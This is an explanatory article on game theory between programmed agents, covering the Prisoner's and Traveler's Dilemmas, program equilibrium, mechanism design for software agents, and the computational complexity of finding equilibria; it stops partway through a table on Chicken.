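# Game theory between programmed artificial agents

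## Games, equilibrium and why people fit the theory badly

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others do. Economists were its main users at first, and political scientists and biologists later adopted it. In a growing number of these situations, a person or firm chooses a computer program and leaves the decisions to it, for instance when trading shares or setting prices. These decisions can have large effects very quickly. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost about 9 percent in a very short time and high-frequency traders, who rely on algorithms, played a major role. Research on games between programmed agents examines which outcomes such programs can reach and sustain, and above all whether they can cooperate when their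 owners' interests conflict. The subject is appealing partly because of the claim that programs fit the assumptions of game theory better than people do. People fit those assumptions badly, and in some games they earn more as a result.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its vocabulary

A *game* consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most familiar example, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell below is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

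| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *strategy* is a complete plan of play. In a one-round game, it is an action or a set of probabilities for choosing among actions, called a mixed strategy. In a game of many rounds, it is a rule that specifies an action after every possible history of play.

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other player defects, the payoffs are 1 and 0. Defecting is better in both cases, so it is a *dominant* strategy. Most games have no dominant strategies, and for those the usual tool is the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may randomize, as Halpern recounts in *Computer Science and Game Theory*.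 The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, in which both players defect.

An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when no change can make one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, since both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. The other three outcomes are, including the two lopsided ones, because any move away from 5 and 0 leaves the player who has the 5 worse off. An efficient outcome can therefore be unfair. *Welfare*, the sum of the payoffs, gives a finer ranking: 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when one player defects alone, and 2 for mutual defection. Computer scientists often divide the best attainable welfare by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. This ratio, which Halpern discusses, is usually called the price of anarchy, and here it is 3. Games with an equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off than some other outcome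 are called social dilemmas.

A player's *minimax value* is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent's harshest move is to defect, and the best response to defection gives a payoff of 1, so each player's minimax value is 1. A payoff at or above the minimax value is called *individually rational*. No threat can force a player who responds well to accept less than this value.

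### Commitment and repetition

One way out of the dilemma is *commitment*, a binding choice of future behavior. Thomas Schelling, the economist who made the idea central to the study of conflict and bargaining around 1960, argued that a player can gain by giving up freedom of action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a binding promise to cooperate unconditionally does not help, because the other player then defects and gets 5, but a conditional promise does. Suppose that Alice can bind herself, before Bob moves, to match whatever he does. Bob then gets 3 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects, so he cooperates. This works only if Bob can see the commitment and Alice cannot undo it. When no single commitment is enough, players can sometimes proceed in steps. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which two players take turns removing some of their own options. Each removal induces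 the other player to continue, and each player verifies the last step before taking the next. Such a sequence does not always exist, and determining whether it does is NP-hard, which means that no one knows a method that is fast in all large cases.

The more familiar remedy is repetition. Suppose the two players meet repeatedly with no fixed end, and each values a payoff *t* rounds away at γ^*t* of its face value, where γ is a number below 1 that measures patience. Both play grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and defecting forever after. Cooperating throughout is then worth 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects now gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting whenever γ is at least one half, so two reasonably patient players have no reason to defect. The *folk theorem*, really a family of theorems,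 generalizes this result. If the players are patient enough, they can reach every feasible, individually rational payoff in some equilibrium of the repeated game (many versions require each player to get strictly more than the minimax value). As in grim trigger, the players in the proof follow an agreed pattern, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player down to the minimax value.

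Under the theorem, patient players have many equilibria, including cooperating forever for 3 each, taking turns exploiting one another for an average of about 2.5 each, and defecting forever for 1 each. The theorem does not determine which of these the players will settle on. Cooperation of this kind can also collapse. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. As the parameters changed gradually, the largest group able to sustain cooperation went abruptly from everyone to no one. Cooperation also fails when the players know which round is last. Both defect in that round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the first round. Shoham (2008) notes in a survey of computer science and game theory that constant defection is then the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning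 the only one in which every player's plan remains optimal at each point the game could reach.

### Designers choose programs, programs choose actions

When software plays a game, the person or firm it plays for, called the *designer*, chooses the program. The program then chooses an action in the *base game*, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma above. If each program can read the other's code before it acts, the designers are playing a *program game*, in which a move is submitting a program. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that neither designer gains by submitting a different program.

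A strategy that is dominant in the base game need not be dominant in the program game. If the programs cannot read one another, submitting a program amounts to choosing an action in secret, and the designer should submit one that defects. If they can read one another, a designer who changes the program may also change what the opposing program does, so the earlier comparison of 5 with 3 is no longer enough to show that defecting is better. A folk theorem for programs relies on this fact and does not require the game to be repeated. The assumption of rationality now applies to the designers, who compare programs, while the program itself may be a few lines long and do no reasoning. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this convenient, because ordinary equilibrium analysis then applies, but also a gap, because it leaves open how an agent that learns or deliberates for itself ought to do so.

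### People in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Shoham lists several "radical idealizations" of game theory, including that players have an infinite capacity to reason and model one another in an infinite regress. These assumptions are hard to meet even in small games. Halpern counts 2^(2^*n* − 1) strategies in a Prisoner's Dilemma of *n* rounds, which is more than two billion for five rounds. People use rules of thumb instead of searching through these strategies. One such rule is Tit for Tat, which is to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move.

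Many people cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, although defection pays more whatever the opponent does. They do so even when they are anonymous, will never meet again and give up real money by cooperating. The cooperation rate also depends on the size of the payoffs, which should make no difference if defection is dominant for everyone. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and related cooperation rates to two indices. Risk is the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating alone. Temptation is the share of the highest payoff that a player forgoes by not defecting on a cooperator. In the table above, risk is 100 percent and temptation is 40 percent. Mengel found that risk best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games.

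Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. Some of the games in Mengel's data were not strictly Prisoner's Dilemmas, and in others mutual cooperation did not maximize the joint payoff. Once they dropped those games and controlled for the gain from cooperating, neither index had a significant effect. They then ran three experiments with 1,993 participants. In the best controlled one, each person was recruited online and played a single game from a set of eight in which risk, temptation and the gain from mutual cooperation varied independently. People cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection, but risk and temptation made no difference. Temptation lowered cooperation only among people who played several games in a row and could compare them. Because these experiments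 were controlled, they are stronger evidence than Mengel's data about what changes cooperation rates.

It is less clear what this shows about rationality. The experimenters control the money, and Gächter and colleagues make no claim about how money relates to what participants value. Someone who cares about the stranger's earnings may be playing a different game from the one on the screen, and playing it well. Replacing the stranger with a machine removes this complication. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a robot with a fixed strategy, and were told so. The paper reports that those with higher test scores responded more strongly to the probability that the game would continue, which corresponds to γ in the calculation above. Differences in reasoning therefore persist even when no other person's earnings are at stake.

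### The Traveler's Dilemma

In a second game, people's departure from the theory is harder to explain by kindness alone. The economist Kaushik Basu devised the game in 1994 and describes it in *The Traveler's Dilemma*, an article in Scientific American. An airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travelers and does not know what they cost. Each traveler writes down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. If they differ, the traveler who wrote the lower number receives that amount plus $2, and the other receives the lower number minus $2. For example, travelers who write 46 and 100 receive $48 and $44 respectively.

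If both travelers claim 100, each gets $100. But a traveler who expects the other to claim 100 does better by claiming 99, which pays $101, and one who expects 99 does better by claiming 98. This undercutting continues down to 2, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2, which pays them $2 each. If the only allowed claims were 2 and 3, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2 as the dominant choice. The full game has no dominant choice, because a traveler facing a claim of 4 or more does better by claiming something above 2. Reaching the equilibrium therefore takes a long chain of reasoning about the other person's reasoning.

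Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt had students at the University of Virginia play the game for money. Groups of ten to twelve made claims between 80 and 200 cents for ten rounds, with a new random partner each time, and the experimenters varied the reward and penalty from 5 cents to 80. The equilibrium is a claim of 80 cents whatever the size of the penalty. *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* (Holt 2005) gives the results round by round. With a penalty of 80 cents, claims averaged about 120 in the first round and fell close to 80 by the last four. With a penalty of 5 or 10 cents, they started about a dollar above the equilibrium and rose further. The size of the penalty therefore affected whether students moved toward the equilibrium or away from it as they gained experience.

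Holt's explanation is that people respond to the size of a difference in payoff as well as to its sign. In his model, a player picks claim *i* with a probability proportional to exp(π*ᵢ*/μ), where π*ᵢ* is the claim's expected payoff and μ measures how noisy the choice is. If claims go up in steps of ten cents, the penalty and μ are both 10, and a player is certain that the other will claim 80, then claiming 80 pays 80 and every higher claim pays 70. The player then chooses the equilibrium claim with a probability of about 18 percent and each of the twelve others with a probability of about 7 percent. A partner who expects such scattered claims has good reason to claim more than 80, which gives the first player more reason to claim high as well. With a penalty of 50, the probability of claiming 80 rises to more than 92 percent. People also differ in how far they follow the undercutting argument,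 as *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) reports from an experiment that varied both the range of claims and the penalty.

Game theorists also make high claims, so lack of skill cannot fully explain them. In 2002 Tilman Becker, Michael Carter and Jörg Naeve had 51 members of the Game Theory Society play the original version against one another, with a money prize for one player drawn at random. Of the 45 who named a single number, three chose 2, ten chose 100 and 23 chose something from 95 to 99. The player who won the draw had averaged $85 a game, whereas a claim of 2 can never bring in more than $4. Most of these theorists evidently expected high claims from their colleagues and responded sensibly. Basu, writing in Scientific American, blames the premise that rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone is rational, knows that the others are, knows that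 they know it, and so on. He thinks that intuition is right here and that a better logic is still needed to account for it. Brandenburger replied in *Traveler's Dilemma and a new kind of formal reasoning in game theory* that such a logic already exists in interactive epistemology, a field that models what players believe about each other's rationality instead of assuming it.

Players in the traveler's dilemma can earn more by claiming more than the equilibrium amount. Holt describes a classroom session with a penalty of 10 cents in which one pair of students, playing as a team, opened with the equilibrium claim of 80, saw the other side claim 195, and raised their claims. Over four rounds they earned more than the 360 cents they would have made by staying at 80. A constant claim of 200 against the same opponents would have earned 489 cents. A Nobel laureate in economics who tried an online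 version kept his claims near 130 and made about a quarter less than a law student who had faced the same sequence of opponents. Undercutting an opponent slightly pays in this game, but a player who claims far less than the opponent gives up more than the reward brings in. If both sides claim the equilibrium amount, they get the lowest joint payoff the game allows.

An agent that fits game theory better than a person does may therefore earn less for its owner. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version of the same game, two AI agents each supply half of a service and choose a quality for their half from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if its half is the worse one or 2 if the halves tie. The agents' goals nearly match those of the people they serve, yet the only equilibrium is for both to choose a quality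 of zero. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect standard learning algorithms that consider only their own payoff to end up there, earning 2 each when they could have earned 9 each by both choosing 7.

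## The claim that game theory suits computers better than people

The claim that game theory describes computers better than people developed in the 1980s and 1990s, in research on how machines with different owners should deal with one another. Its early supporters based it on different properties of computers. Some would help programs cooperate, while others would only make programs better at finding an equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

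### Machines with conflicting goals

In the early 1980s, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, the study of AI systems that work alongside one another, generally assumed that the systems shared a goal or at least had goals that didn't conflict. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, called this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it. Their examples included an automated secretary arranging a meeting with someone else's secretary, and military vehicles from two allied armies with different missions. Even enemy vehicles might both gain by avoiding combat for a while.

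In their model, each agent chooses a fallback action and submits a set of outcomes it would accept. If one outcome appears in every agent's set, it becomes the deal, and every agent must carry out its part. If several outcomes appear in every set, a fair arbiter picks one. If none does, each agent takes its fallback action.

Rosenschein and Genesereth prove that rational agents under these rules cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent loses nothing by offering the outcome in which it defects alone and gets 5. It has no reason to offer the outcome in which it cooperates alone and gets 0, because defecting brings at least 1 without any deal. Both agents reason this way, so neither lopsided outcome can become the deal. Each agent then loses nothing by also offering mutual cooperation, and may get 3 instead of 1, so both offer it and it becomes the deal.

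This result depends on the model's assumption that promises are enforced. The proof gives no other reason for a machine to keep its promise when breaking it would yield 5. Even with enforcement, agents may fail to reach a deal in some games. In Chicken, each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way. An agent that expects its opponent to accept a modest payoff gains by offering only its own favorite outcome. If both agents do this, their offers do not overlap and there is no deal. For a similar game, Rosenschein and Genesereth suggest that each agent offer both lopsided outcomes as a package, so that the arbiter can choose between them.

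They did not yet argue that game theory suits machines especially well. They borrowed its payoff tables but complained that game theorists used the word "rational" loosely, and they wanted a theory that did not assume that other agents were rational.

### Two reasons for the claim

Zlotkin and Rosenschein made the claim explicitly in their 1996 paper *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, which described a "particularly serendipitous match" between game theory and systems of computers with different owners. They considered a player who follows a complete plan of play an imperfect model of people but a suitable one for computers, because programming a computer makes the notion of a strategy concrete.

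Their practical aim was to work out which rules of interaction the designers of separate machines should agree on. Other researchers had used game theory to ask how to program a computer for a given interaction. They had pursued the question of rules in a 1994 book, *Rules of Encounter*, which a Hebrew University page on early research there lists as the most frequently cited reference. They thought good rules should lead to Pareto efficient agreements and be stable, meaning that no designer gains by switching to an agent with a different strategy. They also preferred rules that were simple, treated all agents alike and needed no central decision maker. These aims can conflict. When agents had to declare how much their goals were worth to them, a strict rule was more stable than a tolerant one but less efficient.

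In *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents* (1995), the economist Hal Varian gave a different reason for the claim. He accepted the criticism that game theory takes a "hyper-rational" view of human behavior, but suggested that this view might suit software agents, which presumably can compute much better than people. *Markets and Computation*, an essay on software markets, makes the weaker claim that economic principles apply to decision-making agents in general, including software. This could be true even if programs were no more rational than their owners.

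### Five properties behind the claim

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's argument requires only that a program's behavior follow rules set in advance. A program that always claims $100 in the Traveler's Dilemma meets this condition, and so does one that searches through millions of options. Few people could say what they would do after every possible history of a repeated game, but a program's code determines what it would do, apart from any random draws. Game theorists therefore have a definite strategy to analyze, though not necessarily a good one.

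By Varian's argument, more computing power should bring play closer to equilibrium, at least in games where a machine can find one. No known method finds an equilibrium quickly in every large game. If play did move closer to equilibrium, game theory would predict behavior more accurately, but players would earn less in games like the Traveler's Dilemma.

Commitment produces cooperation in Rosenschein and Genesereth's deals. A program commits its owner only if the owner cannot stop or replace it. Designers could then use programs to make conditional promises that people find hard to make credible, such as Alice's promise to match whatever Bob does. But an owner who sees the other side cooperate has a reason to stop or replace the program, so something else, such as an enforceable contract, has to prevent this.

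Designers can also choose their agents' goals. If a designer gives a program an explicit objective, a game theorist can read the payoffs from it, whereas the money in an experiment with people may not capture everything they care about. The designer could also choose an objective that makes cooperation easier. However, choosing goals well for each agent separately is not enough, as Conitzer and Oesterheld's game about service quality showed.

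Finally, one program can in principle read another's code, while people have to guess at each other's intentions. Readable code would let a designer check a conditional commitment before relying on it. It matters most when the code's designer can no longer change it, because cooperation can then become an equilibrium in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. If the program runs in secret, defection remains dominant, however powerful the program is and however firmly its designer has fixed its strategy.

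### Designing the rules

The early researchers mostly tried to reach efficient outcomes without readable code, by choosing rules under which self-interested agents would produce those outcomes. Economists call this approach *mechanism design*.

In one example from this research, a telephone collects bids from the computers of three long-distance carriers each time its owner dials. The lowest prices the carriers can accept are 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. Suppose first that the lowest bidder wins and is paid what it bid. The carrier that could accept 18 cents then has an incentive to bid higher. If it guesses that no rival will go below 22, it may bid 21 and lose the call to a rival that bids 20. The call then costs more to carry than it needed to. Carriers also have a reason to spend money predicting one another's bids.

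In a second-price or *Vickrey* auction, the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. The first carrier bids 18, wins and receives 20. To see why it should bid truthfully, let *c* be a carrier's lowest acceptable price and *r* the lowest bid among its rivals. A carrier that wins gains *r* − *c* whatever it bid, so its bid affects only whether it wins.

- If *r* is above *c*, winning is profitable, and a bid of *c* wins. A bid above *r* would lose a profitable call.
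- If *r* is below *c*, winning would mean a loss, and a bid of *c* avoids it. A bid below *r* would win the call at a loss.

If *r* equals *c*, the carrier gains nothing either way. No bid does better than *c*, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. In exchange, the customer pays 20 cents instead of the 18 that an honest low bidder would have received under the first rule.

The proof does not require hyper-rational agents. A carrier needs no model of its rivals, and a program that submits the carrier's true price does as well as any other. Rules like these therefore reduce the need for computing power, which Varian's version of the claim relies on.

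Honesty is harder to ensure when agents bargain over who does what. In another example, two delivery agents share a circular route of eight units that starts and ends at a post office. Each has letters that would take eight units of travel to deliver alone. If both declare their letters honestly, they toss a coin and one of them delivers everything, so each expects to travel four units. But suppose one agent hides a letter for an address one unit away, so that its remaining letters appear to need a trip of only six units. It can then refuse any deal that requires it to travel eight. The other agent makes the full trip, and the dishonest agent travels two units to deliver the hidden letter.

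Changing the permitted deals removes this advantage. The agents can agree to choose at random which of them delivers everything, with the probability set to maximize the product of their apparent savings, as Nash proposed for bargaining problems. If *p* is the probability that the dishonest agent makes the full trip, its apparent saving is 6 − 8*p* and the other agent's is 8*p*, and the product is largest when *p* is 3/8. The rest of the time, the dishonest agent must still make a two-unit trip, so it travels 4.25 units on average, slightly more than if it had been honest.

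Varian describes a more general form of the Vickrey auction. Each participant reports how much it values every possible allocation, and a central authority picks the allocation with the highest total value. Each participant then pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the others receive. Suppose three identical items are for sale. Alice values her first item at 10, a second at 8 and a third at 5, while Bob's values are 9, 7 and 6. The best allocation gives Alice two items, worth 18 to her, and Bob one, worth 9 to him. Without Alice, Bob would have had all three, worth 22 to him, so Alice pays 22 − 9 = 13. Without Bob, Alice would have had all three, worth 23 to her, so Bob pays 23 − 18 = 5. Their net gains are 5 and 4, and the seller receives 18.

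Truthful reporting is again a dominant strategy. Let *u*(*x*) be the value of allocation *x* to one participant, and let *S*(*x*) be the total value that the others report for it. After the payment, the participant's payoff is *u*(*x*) + *S*(*x*) − *K*, where *K* is the highest total that the others could have had without this participant. The participant cannot influence *K*. The central authority chooses *x* to maximize the participant's reported value plus *S*(*x*), so if the participant reports *u*(*x*) truthfully, the authority maximizes the participant's own payoff.

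The same rule can resolve a social dilemma. In another of Varian's examples, three people have 10 units of money each and can contribute to a shared good. Every unit contributed is worth 0.4 to each of them, or 1.2 in total, but the contributor loses 0.6. Without the rule, they contribute nothing and keep their 10. Under Varian's rule, all three contribute everything and each ends up with 16, of which 12 is the value of the shared good and 4 is a payment from the central authority. The authority therefore has to find 12 units of money to pay all three. Varian shows that if the only choice is whether to provide the good at its best level, a related mechanism raises money for the authority instead of costing it money.

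### What an agent can give away

Varian also warned about putting software agents into markets. An agent that buys on someone's behalf must store the highest price its owner would pay. A seller who learns that figure can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer at that price and keep the whole gain from the trade. People can usually keep such figures private, but readable code could expose them. The transparency that lets one designer check another's commitments can therefore also leave an owner open to exploitation.

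An agent can also reveal its limit through its behavior. Suppose a selling agent accepts any offer above its reservation price, the lowest price its owner will take. A buyer can start at zero and raise the offer in small steps until the agent accepts, and so pay barely more than the reservation price. Varian compares this with the Australian government's 1993 auction of satellite television licenses. Ucom won a license with a bid of A$212 million and then defaulted. The government turned to the second-highest bidder, which was also Ucom. After several more defaults, the company paid A$117 million, and the affair delayed pay television in Australia by at least a year.

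Varian's answer is to choose a mechanism in which telling the truth is a dominant strategy, so that an agent can reveal its owner's valuation without putting the owner at a disadvantage. According to a theorem called the *revelation principle*, for any mechanism in which participants have dominant strategies, there is another that produces the same outcome when they report their private information truthfully. A participant's best message in the original mechanism can depend only on what that participant knows, so the central authority can ask for that information and work out the message itself.

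This protects the owner only as long as the seller follows the rules and does not use the information elsewhere. Varian notes that records of past behavior can help a seller estimate what a buyer will pay, but leaves open how to prevent this. Sellers may also prefer other rules, because a Vickrey auction does not generally maximize revenue. Varian cites New Zealand, where the government's sale of radio spectrum by second-price auction had unfortunate results because it had not set a minimum price.

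### Later versions of the claim

Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, named the ideal software agent *machina economicus*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. They argued that if AI research produces such agents, or comes close enough, economists' theories about how to design rules may prove more relevant to machines than to people. In Harvard SEAS's *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview about the article, Parkes gave internet advertising as an existing example. Advertisers report their budgets and goals to a search engine, whose algorithms then act on them, roughly in line with the revelation principle.

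Parkes thought perfect rationality would almost surely remain out of reach for machines in many complex settings, and that they might need an economic theory of their own. His example of success was heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker that researchers had effectively solved after decades of work. He also described how an agent could learn its owner's preferences by observing the owner's choices, but noted that this assumes those choices are rational. An agent that learns from an inconsistent person may therefore be very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

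Economists have since begun to study how to design markets for such agents. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) considers AI agents that search, negotiate and transact for people, and leaves their net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

Varian (2023), in *AI and mechanism design*, repeated his earlier passage on hyper-rationality and added three more differences between machines and people: machines do not press the wrong button because they are tired, they can train by playing against one another, and they do not care whether they survive. He argues that the last difference makes threats from machines more plausible. The other side has good reason to doubt a person who threatens to blow up both sides unless it gives in, but a machine's owner can build another machine. This argument bases the claim that game theory suits computers better on commitment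 as well as computing power. It also shows that commitment can serve coercion as well as cooperation, which matters when each side tries to commit first.

Varian also weakens the claim with examples from the military analyst Paul Scharre. An AI trained on a standard 19-by-19 Go board played very poorly on a simpler 13-by-13 board. Engineers working for DARPA, the American military research agency, built a sensor to detect approaching soldiers and challenged eight Marines to get past it. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two crept along under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had not been trained on such behavior and did not recognize it as a threat. A machine can thus have a definite strategy and ample computing power and still fail in ways that the model of a hyper-rational player would not predict.

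Conitzer and Oesterheld depart furthest from the original claim. They argue that advanced AI agents differ from the players that game theorists have usually studied, and that the theory needs new foundations. For instance, an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself could reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, which is a reason to cooperate. On the standard analysis, the agent should still defect, because neither agent's choice causes the other's. Philosophers disagree about which argument is right. The question is far more practical for software than for people, because software is routinely copied.

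Conitzer and Oesterheld also give an example of how readable code might matter. Two charitable funds have $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2, but each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 and gets nothing from cleaning the other town's streets. If both spend their money locally, each fund's payoff is 30,000. If both fight global warming, each gets 40,000, because each also benefits from the other's spending. A fund that spends locally while the other fights global warming gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both funds let open-source AI systems decide, perhaps because donors demand transparency. Each system could then make its donation depend on what the other's code does.

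However, agents may not learn to use such conditional programs. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms learned to defect in repeated games and program games, even though both kinds of game have cooperative equilibria.

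## Computational limits on perfectly rational machines

Varian's argument that game theory suits software assumes that more computing power brings a program closer to perfect rationality. A perfectly rational player chooses a best response to whatever the other players do. To do this, a program has to predict its opponents or find an equilibrium. No program can predict every opponent, and finding an equilibrium can apparently take too long to be practical. But some of these limits make it easier for programs to cooperate.

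### No program can outguess every other program

Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, remarked that one could easily name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium for games in which a move can reveal information, each with a serious case in its favor. "Be rational" was therefore not yet a usable instruction for a machine. The second part of the essay (Binmore, 1988) explores what modeling rational players as computing machines would require.

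One obstacle appears in Matching Pennies, a game in which Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins a dollar from Bob if the choices match, and Bob wins a dollar from Alice if they differ. Suppose that each submits a program that reads the other's code and then prints a choice. Alice believes that her program, M, prints a winning choice against every program Bob could submit. Bob can defeat it with a program, D, that takes three steps:

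1. It reconstructs its own code, which a standard programming trick makes possible.
2. It runs M on that code to find out what M will choose against D.
3. It prints the opposite.

Whether M chooses heads or tails against D, D chooses the opposite and Alice loses. She would have won with the other choice, so M did not give a best response. Bob can build such a D for any M that always prints a choice. Logicians call this a diagonal argument. Alan Turing used one in 1936 to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

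Bob's program needs enough time to run Alice's. If both face the same deadline and Alice has a much faster computer, her program can instead run Bob's to the end and match its choice. More computing power therefore helps a program respond to its opponents only if they have less, so two designers cannot both have this advantage.

Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited time and memory. A similar result holds when Anderlini considers only machines that optimize economically. He attributes both results to the impossibility of always deciding whether another player is rational.

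Whether a universal best response exists can also depend on what happens when a program never finishes. Suppose Alice and Bob want to meet but prefer different restaurants, and each goes to a default restaurant if their program prints nothing. Alice could submit a program that runs Bob's and copies its answer. If the two programs wait for each other forever, both people go to their defaults. If the defaults are the same restaurant, Alice's program is a best response to every program Bob could submit, but if they differ, then for any program Alice submits, Bob can again write one that defeats it. Later researchers avoided endless mutual simulation in other ways, for example by having programs search for proofs about one another with the help of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.

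The diagonal argument does not apply to games with a dominant strategy, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or a Vickrey auction, because a program can choose its best move without predicting what the other players will do.

Programs that cannot read one another's code might learn to predict each other through repeated play. Foster and Young, in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, show that in some games where players are uncertain about their opponents' payoffs, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict one another even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction, the opponent can observe the move and may then behave differently in the next round.

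An agent that knows its opponent's strategy exactly may still be unable to find a best response. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, discuss opponents that are finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Some automaton is always a best response to such an opponent. A Turing machine can always find it, but there may be no automaton that can. Against more powerful opponents, even a Turing machine may be unable to find a best response. Dargaj and Simonsen (2023) characterized the infinitely repeated two-player games in which some computable strategy has no computable best response.

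### The cost of finding an equilibrium

A less demanding standard is that programs play some Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a program can find one by linear programming, which maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. This takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. For other games, Nash proved that an equilibrium exists, but his proof gives no fast way to find it.

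The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of problems, PPAD, that captures this situation. Its defining problem involves a huge network of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow entering and one leaving each point. Given a point where a path begins, the task is to find another point where a path begins or ends. One must exist, because the network is finite and the path cannot revisit a point. But the network can be exponentially larger than its description, so following the path may take far too long. The classic Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games follows a similar path and takes exponentially many steps in the worst case.

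Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium among four or more players is PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. Two teams extended the result to three players. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, then extended it to two players. Many had hoped for a fast algorithm in that case because two-player games have a simpler structure. Computer scientists believe that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved this.

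Approximate equilibria are easier to find, but only if the permitted error is not too small. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a known algorithm finds strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by switching, in time *n*^(O(log *n*/ε²)) for a game of size *n*. This is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. Chen and colleagues show that the problem becomes PPAD-complete again if the permitted error must shrink as a power of 1/*n*. Slightly perturbing the payoffs at random does not remove the difficulty.

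These are worst-case results. When the payoffs are entirely random, an algorithm can find an equilibrium of a two-player game in polynomial time. Shoham also mentions experiments in which a fairly simple search algorithm clearly outperformed more sophisticated ones. A designer may therefore have no trouble with a particular game, but cannot count on a method that works quickly for every game.

### The cost of finding a good equilibrium

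A game may have both efficient and wasteful equilibria, so designers will usually want to know whether a good one exists. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that questions of this kind are NP-hard. In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) strengthened most of Gilboa and Zemel's results with a single construction that turns a logic puzzle into a game.

The puzzle has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "*x* is true or *y* is false." A solution makes every clause true. In the game, each player either names a literal (a variable together with a value), a variable or a clause, or plays a fallback action. Two players who name compatible literals get 1 each, and two who contradict each other get −2 each. If both play the fallback, they each get 0. If only one does, that player gets 1 and the other gets −2. Both playing the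 fallback is therefore always an equilibrium.

Each solution to the puzzle gives a better equilibrium, in which both players name the literals of that solution, each with probability 1/*n*, and get 1. Naming a clause instead gives a player 2 if the opponent's literal is not in the clause and 2 − *n* if it is. When the literals satisfy the clause, at least one of them is in it, so naming the clause gives at most 2(*n* − 1)/*n* + (2 − *n*)/*n* = 1 on average, which is no improvement. When the literals leave a clause false, naming that clause gives 2, so a player would gain by switching to it and there is no equilibrium. The variable actions similarly prevent players from leaving a variable out.

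If the logic puzzle has a solution, some equilibrium gives the players a total of 2, the highest welfare possible in the game. If it has none, the only equilibrium gives them 0. Any method that quickly told these cases apart would also quickly solve the puzzle, which is NP-hard. Determining whether a game has a Pareto efficient equilibrium, or even more than one equilibrium, is therefore NP-hard too. Two designers whose programs have settled on a poor equilibrium may have no practical way to find out whether they could do better.

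### Correlated equilibrium

The problem becomes much easier if the players can receive advice. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept due to Robert Aumann, a device picks a combination of actions at random from a known distribution and shows each player only their own action. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by choosing a different action. Halpern notes that Gilboa and Zemel found a polynomial-time method for deciding whether some correlated equilibrium gives every player at least a given payoff, although the same question about Nash equilibria is NP-complete.

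Chicken shows how this works. Alice chooses the row and Bob the column.

| | Bob yields | Bob stands firm |
|---|---|---|
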